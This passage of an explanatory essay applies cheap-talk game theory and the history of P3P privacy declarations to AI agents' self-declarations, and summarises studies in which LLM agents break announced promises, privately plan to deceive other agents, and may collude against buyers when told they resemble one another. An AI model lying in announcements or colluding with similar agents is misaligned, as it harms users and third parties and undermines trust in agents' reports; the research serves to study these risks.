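Comparing labels would have missed the conflict, because both companies could truthfully declare confidentiality and careful record-keeping. But the norm checker can also miss a conflict. In the third row, it finds the overlap only if it treats a cost sheet as a document used in a quote. A formal checker needs someone to write that definition, while a language model can infer it from the wording but may sometimes get it wrong.

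Norms that bind different agents can also block a task. Suppose the buyer's agent must not release cost data until it has a quote, and the foundry's agent must not quote until it has seen the cost data. The two can never begin, even though neither agent's rules contain a contradiction and no obligation conflicts with a prohibition. To find this kind of deadlock, a checker has to test whether any permitted order of actions completes the whole task. Osman's roadmap therefore covers the alignment of multi-agent systems as well as individual agents.

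### When similarity is a reason to cooperate

In one setting, similarity does bear directly on whether agents should trust each other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) describes a model in which two players each submit a policy, such as a program, before a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are, and uses it to choose an action. Suppose both players submit "cooperate if the difference is close to zero, otherwise defect". The policies match, so both cooperate, and with the payoffs used earlier each player earns 3. If one player submits "always defect" instead, the difference rises, the other policy defects in response, and the player who switched earns 1. Neither player gains by changing its policy alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, which it never is in the ordinary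 one-shot game. This result depends on a measurement that both players can rely on, which Oesterheld and colleagues take as given.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to a similarity score simply given as text. They had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma after telling each that its similarity to the other player was 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times.

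A score like this gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Suppose that an agent that cooperates loses 1 and the other gains 2, and that two similar agents are both defecting. If one believes with probability *b* that the other will switch to cooperation if it does, it expects to gain 2*b* − 1 by switching, which is positive when *b* is above one half. Kundu and colleagues develop this reasoning into an equilibrium concept and find the same threshold in their own game, above which full cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind.

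Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning, but causal decision theorists reject it on the ground that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting yields more whatever the value of *b*.

Most of the models behaved as if they accepted it. Without any mention of similarity, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine went from full defection at 0% to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often treating the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at a score of 80%, but in none at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

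The players don't seem to cooperate out of goodwill. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the players' written reasoning and found appeals to the player's own payoff in every setting, but few to the welfare of both players. Arguments of the form "we think alike, so we will choose alike" became more common as scores rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning.

The effect has limits. Cooperation became much harder with more than two players, and some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the same measure as a difference instead of a similarity. In the Stag Hunt, where an agent has good reason to cooperate if it expects the other to, the score mattered mostly when it was low.

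### Scores that mean nothing

The researchers next told the models where the score came from. They named seven published benchmarks, on subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality and expert knowledge, and their own test about cooperating with similar agents. They also included two controls, in which the score compared sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls and so gave the agents no information about each other.

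The source of the score made little difference. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score reached 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B had cooperated in the earlier test after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues suggest that a score that carries no evidence about the other agent's behaviour may work merely as a "persuasive label". They cite an experiment in which people were similarly more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

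They then replaced the invented scores with measured ones. Five models answered questions from four of the benchmarks, and the researchers computed similarity in two ways. In the first, a fixed formula compared the answers, usually by counting how often the two models agreed. In the second, each model read another's answers and explanations and judged the similarity itself, without seeing its own answers. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing only the resulting score. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

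| Benchmark behind the score | Formula | Models' own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 73% | 73% |
| Personality traits | 71% | 63% |
| Decision-theory problems | 43% | 55% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2% | 62% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who plans to let agents assess each other. On the expert questions, the models' answers differed so much that the formula's scores led to almost no cooperation, yet the same models judged one another to be quite similar and cooperated accordingly. Their judgments depended more on which model was judging than on the model it judged or the benchmark. Judges also saw less similarity when they were shown only the other model's decisions, without the explanations. Reasons in a declaration help predict new cases, but this finding counts against relying on them, because a well-explained answer can make an agent seem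 more like the reader than its decisions justify.

These habits may fade. Kundu and colleagues expect that future models could examine the basis of a score more critically, and several of the models they tested were small. More capable models might also become more responsive to similarity. The researchers cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

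That could hurt the buyer. If two foundries bid for the pump contract with agents built on the same model, each agent may reason that if it keeps its price high, the other will too. The agents would be compatible at the buyer's expense. Kundu and colleagues warn of this kind of collusion against users and third parties.

A high similarity score shouldn't persuade the buyer to send its cost data either, even if the score is accurate. The argument for cooperating with a similar agent applies to two agents that face the same choice and make it without seeing what the other did. Here, the buyer chooses whether to share the data, and the foundry later chooses whether to resell it. By then the foundry's agent has the file, so it needn't worry that choosing to resell would mean the buyer had withheld the data.

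## What an unverified declaration tells the receiver

Suppose the buyer's agent finds no conflict between its own declaration and the foundry's. The foundry has declared "we keep customer data confidential", and the agent has no way to check this. A foundry that does keep data confidential makes this declaration to get the cost data, which would help it win the pump contract, while a reseller makes it to get data it can sell. Since the declaration is free to make, both kinds of foundry make it, and it doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

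Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a foundry is confidential once it has made the declaration. Confidential suppliers are 70% of the total and all of them declare confidentiality. Resellers are the other 30%, and all of them declare it too:

(0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7

The agent's belief hasn't moved. It needs to be above 0.8, so sharing is still worth −5 and the agent declines.

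### Pooling and babbling

Agents of different types pool when they send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing from it about the sender's type. Better wording can't fix this, because if one wording made the buyer more likely to share than any other, every reseller and every confidential foundry would use it. The buyer's belief after reading it would be 0.7, so the buyer would decline.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show when pooling happens by changing one detail of a job interview. A company, Rayco, has a demanding job that suits an able worker and an undemanding job that suits a less able one. If Sally, the applicant, would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells Rayco how able she is, and Rayco believes her. If the demanding job instead pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.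 Rayco thinks she is equally likely to be able or less able, and it loses more by overrating her than by underrating her, so it gives her the undemanding job even if she is able. Like an able Sally, a confidential foundry loses the work because others would make the same claim falsely.

Talk can also fail when nobody has a reason to lie. In a babbling equilibrium, the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to make its messages depend on the truth. Because they don't, the receiver is right to ignore them. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, including the one where Sally has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium absurd in that game, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

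Agents built on language models can also ask whether the sender would gain by making a false declaration. If the foundry declares that it can't cast aluminium, the buyer's agent can probably believe it, because a foundry rarely gains by turning away work it could do. The agent can't trust the foundry's promise of confidentiality on the same grounds, because a foundry that would break the promise also wants the buyer to believe it.

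An agent may also prefer to say nothing. Suppose the foundry knows which of two redesigns is cheaper to cast. If it tells the buyer, the buyer will pay it only to make the part, but if it keeps quiet, the buyer will pay it a higher fee to choose the design as well. Farrell and Rabin analyse a game of this form and find an equilibrium in which the informed side reveals everything, but it requires the listener to interpret even "I won't tell you" as meaning one option or the other. They think this is implausible between parties who share a language. Cheap talk can therefore convey less than the incentives allow.

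Sobel's (2007) slides, also titled *Cheap Talk*, contrast these games with two others in which messages can reveal more. In a signalling game, the sender's payoff depends on the message itself, as when a weak student must work harder than a strong one for the same degree. In a game with verifiable information, the truth limits which messages the sender can choose. A clean report from a competent auditor is close to this, since a reseller would have trouble getting one.

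### When the sender wants slightly too much

A reseller wants the whole cost sheet, regardless of the effect on the buyer. Other foundries may want only slightly more than the buyer would choose to send. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information a sender can convey when it partly shares the receiver's interests.

Suppose foundries differ in how well they protect data, on a scale *t* from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The foundry knows its own *t* and the buyer doesn't. The buyer chooses what share *y* of the cost sheet to send and would like *y* to equal *t*. The foundry would like *y* to equal *t* + *b*. It doesn't want more data than that, because a leak would cost it a customer. The bias *b* measures how far apart the two sides are, and both know its value. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal:

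- buyer's loss: (*y* − *t*)²
- foundry's loss: (*y* − *t* − *b*)²

A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare solves this version step by step. With *b* = 0.1, exact reports fail because a foundry at 0.5 would report 0.6 if the buyer took reports at face value. If the buyer learned to subtract 0.1, the foundry would report 0.7, and it would offset any other fixed discount in the same way.

A rougher report can work. Let the foundry say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *c*. After "low", the buyer knows that *t* is between 0 and *c*, so it sends the midpoint, *c*/2. After "high", it sends (1 + *c*)/2. A foundry exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal, *c* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the two amounts:

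*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the line falls at 0.3, and the buyer sends 15% of the sheet after "low" and 65% after "high". A foundry at 0.25 would like 35%. Saying "low" gets it 20 points too little and saying "high" gets it 30 points too much, so it truthfully says "low". It would prefer to exaggerate slightly, but the only exaggeration available is too large.

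More classes are possible when the bias is smaller. To keep the foundry on each dividing line indifferent, each class has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest class has length *L*, then *N* classes fill the scale when *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1. Since *L* must be positive, *N* classes can exist only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

| Bias *b* | Largest possible number of classes |
|---|---|
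| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so the message conveys nothing |

With no information, the buyer sends half the sheet every time, and its average loss is 0.083. A report with only two classes, split at 0.3, reduces that loss by 63%, to 0.031. The foundry's average loss falls by the same amount, so both sides prefer the rough report to none.

The result also implies that if a declaration asked these foundries for a security score out of 100, the buyer could learn no more from it in equilibrium than from "low" or "high". The result assumes that the buyer knows the foundry's bias. In the pump example the buyer doesn't, because the foundry might be slightly greedy or might be a reseller, whose bias is far too large for any message to be informative.

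### Promises about future conduct

An agent can announce what it intends to do as well as describe what it already is, and announcing an intention can change its own incentives. Farrell and Rabin use two tests for such messages. A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if carrying it out is the sender's best choice once the sender thinks the receiver believes it.

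Suppose two agents must use the same file format for a drawing, and neither cares which. The declaration "I'll use STEP" passes both tests. The sender wants the other agent to expect STEP if and only if it plans to use STEP itself. Once the other agent expects STEP, using any other format would make the exchange fail.

The table applies the tests to the two games introduced earlier, with the same payoffs.

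| Promise | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: "I'll send an accurate forecast" | No. If the other agent cooperates, the speaker earns 5 by breaking the promise and 3 by keeping it | No. A speaker that plans to defect earns 5 if the other cooperates and 1 if it doesn't |
| Stag Hunt: "I'll reserve capacity" | Yes. If the other foundry reserves, the speaker earns 5 by reserving and 3 by chasing local jobs | No. A speaker that plans to chase local jobs earns 3 if the other reserves and 1 if it doesn't |

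The promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails both tests, but the one in the Stag Hunt is harder to judge. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk should fail there too. A foundry that plans to chase local jobs still wants its rival to reserve capacity and stay out of the local market, so it would make the promise whether or not it meant to keep it. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do".

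This objection depends on the payoffs. If a foundry earned 1 from local jobs whatever its rival did, it would gain nothing by luring the rival away, and its promise would be more credible. The payoffs also determine how confident the receiver must be that the promise will be kept before acting on it. In the game used here, the threshold is one third. In the version that Farrell and Rabin take from Aumann, two stag hunters earn 9 each, a lone stag hunter earns 0, a lone rabbit hunter earns 8 and two rabbit hunters earn 7 each. If *p* is the probability that the other player hunts stag, hunting stag is better only when 9*p* > 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or *p* > 7/8, which is more confidence than most promises from a stranger would justify.

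### Why agents might still believe a promise

Farrell and Rabin see the force of Aumann's argument but still expect talk to help in the Stag Hunt. One reason is that a message can give both sides something to coordinate on, even if it is poor evidence of what the speaker intends. "Let's both reserve" picks out one of two equilibria, and each foundry then has to believe only that the other will treat the suggestion as the obvious plan. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. In his example, people who had arranged to meet in New York without saying where would mostly try Grand Central Station. An explicit suggestion can direct them to a better place than custom would.

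Agents coordinate better when only one of them proposes a plan. When each proposes the plan it prefers, the proposals can conflict and leave them without an agreed plan. Farrell and Rabin cite experiments in which players coordinated much better with one-way communication than with two-way communication, although the speakers also had no incentive to keep many of the two-way announcements.

The experimental study *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* partly supports both sides. Players who couldn't communicate drifted to the worse equilibrium, and communication moved them towards the better one. But the effect of communication depended on the payoffs. As Aumann had argued, agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice.

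Some senders may also dislike lying. Farrell and Rabin cite bargaining experiments in which people who could talk realised more of the gains from trade than is theoretically possible for self-interested traders with private information. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Economists can model this reluctance as a loss of utility from lying. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a second channel on which misreporting lowers the sender's utility, and studies what happens as that loss becomes small.

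How much honesty would the buyer need? If a share *h* of resellers refuse to make a false declaration, the buyer's belief after hearing one is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3(1 − *h*)),

which exceeds 0.8 only if *h* is above 5/12, or about 42%. If half of all resellers refused to lie, the belief would be 0.82 and sharing would be worth about 1.2. That is a profit, but a thin one, and it would attract more of the resellers who don't mind lying. How far language-model agents do what they declare is a question for experiments.

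Future business gives a self-interested foundry a reason to keep its word. Suppose the buyer would cancel all later orders if it traced a leak to the foundry. With a one-in-ten chance of being traced, resale is unprofitable only if those orders are worth more to the foundry than ten times what the data would sell for. The chance may be even lower, since the buyer can't see the resale. A contract can add a bond or a penalty to the loss. In each case, the foundry's incentive comes from what it could lose, and the declaration helps mainly by clarifying what counts as a breach.

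The same logic can work against the buyer. Farrell and Rabin describe two rival firms, one of which says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If the firms will meet often enough, each can deter cheating by threatening to go back to competing, so an agreement to keep prices high can sustain itself. The offer isn't self-signalling, because a firm would like its rival to cut output even if it had no intention of cutting its own. Farrell and Rabin still doubt that such talk is harmless, and note that antitrust law disapproves of it. Two foundries' agents that exchange declarations before bidding could make each other the same offer.

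### The secret handshake

In a large population of agents, a free signal can help cooperators find each other, at least for a while. Arthur Robson described how in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). In his evolutionary model, each type of agent follows a fixed rule instead of reasoning about what to do, and types with higher payoffs become more common.

In a population of foundries that all defect in the Stag Hunt, each earns 1 per encounter. Suppose a few newcomers add an unusual phrase to their messages. Newcomers defect against foundries that don't use the phrase, and also earn 1. When two newcomers meet, they recognise the phrase, cooperate and earn 5 each. The newcomers never do worse than the others and sometimes do better, so they spread. A mimic that uses the phrase and then defects earns only 3 against a newcomer, less than the 5 that newcomers earn with each other. Mimics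 therefore can't displace the newcomers once they are established, and the population stays at the better equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the newcomers' gain is temporary. They earn 3 with each other, but a mimic that uses their phrase and then defects earns 5 against a newcomer, which gets 0. Mimics spread until the phrase no longer protects newcomers from defectors, and the population returns to defection.

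Another group can then start using a different phrase. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) studied the resulting cycle with a signal that lowers the sender's payoff. As new types become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. In simulations with more frequent newcomers, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods. It generally did better when mutual cooperation yielded much more than mutual defection and cheating a cooperator yielded only a little extra. In some cases, though, raising the reward for cheating increased cooperation.

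The handshake also requires a signal that nobody else is using. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) reports critics' objection that newcomers cannot recognise each other if the existing population already sends every available message. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) adds that with a finite set of free signals, incumbents can block the handshake by sending each signal some of the time. This objection matters less for agents that write in ordinary language, because they have an almost unlimited supply of phrases, than for agents that choose from a short list of codes.

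Making a signal costly doesn't necessarily keep it reliable. In the model in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), agents condition their behaviour on the signal the other sends. A costly signal spreads when it attracts cooperation, but its success attracts exploiters, and it eventually stops working. A signal's effect also depends on who meets whom. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) models agents that announce their intentions before a Prisoner's Dilemma, and finds that network reciprocity makes these announcements promote cooperation. On a network, agents deal repeatedly with the same neighbours, so cooperators can cluster and have less contact with exploiters than in a fully mixed population.

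An Alignment Card could be informative at first. If the foundries that care most about customer data are the first to publish one, a buyer could learn something from the fact that a foundry has a card. Once buyers reward cards with access to data, foundries that resell data will publish them too. Resale is more like cheating in a Prisoner's Dilemma than chasing local jobs in a Stag Hunt, so the card would be unlikely to stay informative.

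### Websites that declared their privacy practices

The web has already tried machine-readable declarations on a large scale. In April 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, issued the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. A website could publish a full policy in a structured file, stating what data it collected, why, who received it and how long the site kept it (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, 2007, *P3P Deployment on Websites*). A user's software could compare the policy with the user's preferences and warn of a mismatch. The Value Coherence Handshake compares two Alignment Cards in much the same way.

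A site could also send a compact policy with a cookie, the small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser. A compact policy was a string of three- and four-letter codes. For instance, TEL meant the site might use data for telemarketing, and IND meant it might keep data indefinitely. The standard required a full policy behind every compact one, but Microsoft's Internet Explorer, the browser that made the most use of P3P, checked only the compact policy when deciding how to handle cookies.

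*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) describes Internet Explorer's default rules for cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks. The browser rejected such a cookie if it came without a compact policy, or if the policy's codes indicated that the site used the cookie to collect identifiable information without giving users a choice. Rejecting a cookie could break a website's features or cut off its data, so sites had good reason to send codes that the browser would accept. The browser could not check whether the codes were true.

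In August 2010, Leon and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and wrote software that found errors in the codes at 11,176 of them, about 34%. Some policies contained codes that didn't exist, some left out required categories, and some contradicted themselves, for example by declaring telemarketing but no collection of phone numbers. Internet Explorer still accepted about 98% of the faulty policies under its default settings. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check for missing ones.

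Missing codes were the most common fault. Under P3P, a site that omitted a practice was in effect denying that it engaged in it, so an empty policy looked unobjectionable. Lorrie Cranor, who had helped design P3P, explained the trick to Angelique Carson in *Experts say P3P lacks transparency*: "if you don't say anything, then you don't say something unsatisfactory." This is the rule that silence is neutral, and it had the weakness described earlier for Alignment Cards.

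### Mistakes and evasion

Some of the 11,176 sites had faulty policies because of mistakes rather than deception. Their administrators swapped letters, ran codes together or used a code from an early draft of the standard. The number of sites is also higher than the number of people who made these decisions, because six domains that hosted many sites accounted for about 40% of the faulty policies. Carelessness was also common in full policies, where it gained a site nothing because Internet Explorer didn't use them to make decisions about cookies. Leon and colleagues cite an earlier study that found syntax errors in 73% of 14,720 full policies.

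Other policies are hard to explain as mistakes. In 2009 Facebook's compact policy contained only the code HONK, which has no meaning in P3P. By 2010 Facebook had replaced it with two real codes about resolving disputes, which did not describe what data the site collected. Amazon's entire policy was AMZN. Leon and colleagues conclude that the sites probably used these policies to get cookies past the browser.

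Thousands of sites had copied their codes from advice pages. Microsoft's support site suggested the string CAO PSA OUR to fix a problem with cookies in framed pages, though the string lacked required categories. It appeared at 2,756 sites, nearly a quarter of those with errors. An article on the O'Reilly technology blog offered a longer string that would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting", and 4,360 sites used it. That string includes a code meaning that the site keeps no information identified with the visitor.

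The O'Reilly string contained none of the errors that the software could detect, so using it did not put a site among the 11,176. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of the sites that used it by hand. They found no readable privacy policy at 15 of them, and none of the policies at the other 15 properly matched the codes. The 11,176 figure therefore includes many honest mistakes but leaves out what may have been the largest group of false declarations.

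Even the copying wasn't always meant to deceive. Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Carson that a webmaster typically noticed that cookies had stopped working, treated this as a technical fault and pasted in a code that fixed it. In doing so, the webmaster unknowingly wrote a new privacy policy for the company. Something similar could happen at a foundry if an engineer finds that buyers' agents reject its card, asks a coding assistant for one that passes, and publishes it without showing it to whoever handles customer data.

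Some honest companies couldn't describe their data practices accurately with P3P's compact codes. Cranor gave the example of a company that collects both identifiable and anonymous data but uses only the anonymous data for profiling. The codes put both kinds of data in the same category, so a truthful company could look worse than it was, while a copied string of codes always looked fine.

### Who enforced the declarations

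Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding and that consumers could rely on it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already acted against companies over deceptive ordinary-language privacy policies. Leon and colleagues thought the FTC's authority extended to machine-readable policies, but by 2010 the agency had never used it that way. In practice, a site therefore faced almost no penalty for posting a false code.

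Private certification didn't ensure that a site's declaration was accurate. TRUSTe, which awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 391 sites that sent compact policies, and 134 of those policies had errors. Leon and colleagues infer that TRUSTe wasn't reviewing the codes in these policies when it issued its seals.

The browser could have been stricter. Polonetsky argued that people would work harder to get policies right if browsers blocked cookies when the policies were wrong. Leon and colleagues also expected fewer errors if Internet Explorer rejected faulty policies, but warned that errors software can't easily detect might become more common. The O'Reilly string suggests this concern was justified, because it would have passed a stricter format check. A buyer's agent that rejects incomplete Alignment Cards would have the same problem, because a reseller can fill in every field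 and give a false answer only about resale.

The dispute became public in February 2012. Engadget's *Microsoft finds Google bypassed Internet Explorer's privacy settings too* (2012) reported that Microsoft accused Google of using a "nuance" in the P3P specification to get around users' settings. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported Microsoft's complaint that Internet Explorer blocked third-party cookies by default but accepted those from Google because of its P3P policy. Google replied that the technology was "widely non-operational" (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft Accuses Google of Bypassing IE Privacy Settings*). The 2010 figures support Google's claim, although the sites that sent empty or copied codes had helped make it true.

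## How far language-model agents act on what they declare

People wrote the false P3P codes, often without knowing what their company did with the data. But a language-model agent can itself make a promise and later choose whether to keep it, so researchers can put one in a game with known payoffs and compare its words with its actions. The theory of cheap talk predicts that a self-interested agent will keep a promise only when doing so gives it a higher payoff.

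### Promises that researchers assigned

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, would break promises in six one-shot games for three to five players. Each model read the rules, an action it had supposedly announced, and a summary of the other players' announcements, then chose its real action in private. The researchers assigned the announcements themselves, using every possible one in turn, so that all nine models faced the same incentives to break a promise.

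On average, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, 68.2%.

Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six, and each possible announcement came up equally often. An agent that ignored its own announcement would therefore deviate from it by chance in 50% of the two-action scenarios and 83% of the six-action ones, or 66.7% across the six games. GPT-5-mini deviated in exactly 66.7%, and GPT-5 in 63.9%. Having "announced" an action made almost no difference to what these two models did, and only a modest difference to the average model.

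Many of the deviations harmed nobody. In a game called Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. Suppose a model has announced 5 and another player has announced 1. Keeping the promise earns 3 − 10 = −7. Dropping to 1 earns 3 − 2 = 1, and the other players lose nothing, because the lowest effort was going to be 1 anyway.

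Breaking a promise does more harm in the Public Goods game than in Weakest Link. Each player has five tokens and can put some of them in a shared pot, which grows by half before the players divide it equally. With three players, a contributed token returns only half a token to its contributor, so holding back benefits the player and hurts the others. GPT-5 deviated in 83% of scenarios in both games, but its deviations harmed the group only in Public Goods, where all of them did.

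Across all the games, the models took 72.9% of their chances to gain without harming the group and 38.4% of their chances to gain by harming it. That difference suggests some restraint, but a low rate of broken promises isn't always a sign of honesty. Qwen3-30B kept every promised contribution in Public Goods. But in about four-fifths of Weakest Link scenarios, it also passed up a change that would have raised its own payoff without hurting anyone, so it may just have been worse at working out which actions would benefit it.

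The prompts told the models to maximise their payout, and the wording "you publicly announced 3" gave them little reason to treat the number as a promise.

### Promises that agents wrote themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) let the agents write their own announcements. Groups of five agents, run on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick, played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent privately wrote a plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. Afterwards, every agent saw what the others had announced, done and earned, and rated how much it trusted each of them.

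The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | The temptation | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Order the expensive dish when everyone splits the bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half the group go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Take more fish from a lake that may collapse | 74% | 54% | 10% |
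| Volunteer's Dilemma | Leave a necessary job to someone else | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public Goods | Keep tokens and share what others contribute | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | Save effort in case someone else does | 15% | 0% | 25% |

The rates run from 0% to 98.6%, although no single model covers the whole range. Some of the variation fits the theory. Weakest Link resembles the Stag Hunt because full effort is the best reply to full effort. A player that plans to do little also gains nothing if the others work harder, so it has no reason to mislead them. Claude Opus 4.6 agents announced full effort and delivered it in every round.

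The Diner's Dilemma is a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds only 1.2 to their share of the bill, so each diner is better off ordering it whatever the others do. If everyone orders it, each earns 2 instead of the 3 they would earn if everyone ordered the cheap dish. A promise to order cheaply is therefore neither self-committing nor self-signalling. GPT-5.2 agents made that promise and broke it nearly every time.

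Self-interest does not explain how Llama 4 Maverick's agents behaved in the Diner's Dilemma. They broke their announcements as often as GPT-5.2's agents did, but they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, close to the highest average the group could reach, while GPT-5.2's agents each earned 2. Counting broken announcements would not distinguish the two models.

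In about four in five broken announcements across these groups, the agent's private plan already stated a different action from the one it announced. The share was far higher in some games, but GPT-5.2's agents in the Volunteer's Dilemma nearly always changed their choice after announcing it. Agents had to state separately in the planning prompt what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action.

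### Honesty after the first round

Agents often became more honest after they had seen one another act. Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke all of their announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Their orders barely changed; they kept choosing the expensive dish but mostly announced it truthfully.

GPT-5.2 changed in a similar way in Public Goods. It broke 97% of its announcements at first and 5% at the end, but its final payoff was 5.03, close to the 5 that each player gets when nobody contributes. Claude's agents became more cooperative as well as more honest in that game. They broke all their announcements at first and 8% at the end, and their payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, where 7.50 is the payoff if everyone contributes everything. But GPT-5.2 continued to break at least 90% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma,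 and its rate of broken announcements rose from 10% to 33% in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

The buyer's first deal with a foundry resembles the experiment's first round, when most of these rates were at their worst. The buyer also can't count on the later improvement, because the agents in the experiment saw every action after each round and the buyer won't see a resale.

### Agents that read announcements differently

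Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. One Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round in the Diner's Dilemma, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 and the others averaged 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten rounds.

The researchers attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments while the other two models treated them as cheap talk. When the majority announced cheap dishes, the Llama agent ordered one, then helped pay for the expensive ones the majority ordered. Letting it announce last, after reading everyone else's announcement, made it worse off, at 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

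That explanation is incomplete. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents 1.53. The result also depends on the game. In Weakest Link, where a player can't gain by letting others do more, the average gap between the models never exceeded 0.38.

GPT-5.2 and Claude agents treated each other the same way. At first they promised to order cheap dishes but ordered expensive ones. Within a few rounds, they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed at 2. The ratings tracked how well an agent's words predicted its actions, which remained as bad for the group as before.

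A similar misreading could cost the foundry money. Suppose the buyer's agent writes, "We expect to need 500 housings in March." If it means this as a forecast but the foundry's agent reads it as an order, the foundry may turn away other work, even though neither agent has lied. Writing commitments in Singh's form would expose the difference before anyone reserved capacity. Shi and colleagues leave open whether explicit instructions about what an announcement means would close the gap between models.

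### When a message helps

Messages have helped agents much more in games where they have good reason to believe each other. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play a Stag Hunt. Each earned 10 if all four hunted the stag. If anyone hunted a hare, the hare hunters earned 3 and the stag hunters earned nothing. In a pilot study published that October, groups of four different open-weight models cooperated 0% of the time without communicating and 96.7% of the time when each agent could first broadcast a single word.

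Theory gives more reason to expect this result here than in the Stag Hunt used earlier. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so Robert Aumann's objection to such promises doesn't apply. Without messages, though, hunting the stag is risky, because it is the better choice only if there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will join in. If they decide independently, each must be at least 67% likely to do so. A one-word message from each agent was enough to pass that threshold.

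Groups made up of two pairs from the same model families cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% of the time with them. GPT-4o and o1-preview went from no cooperation without messages to full cooperation with them. All of these models date from 2024.

More cooperation didn't always leave the agents better off. In a ten-round public goods game studied by Madmoun and Lahlou, each contributed token returned only 0.4 tokens to its contributor, and players could spend tokens to punish one another. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of what players could give, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. The researchers found that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the researchers raised the return to a full token, agents no longer lost tokens by contributing. With messages, they contributed everything and earned slightly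 more than without them.

### Messages that steady an agent

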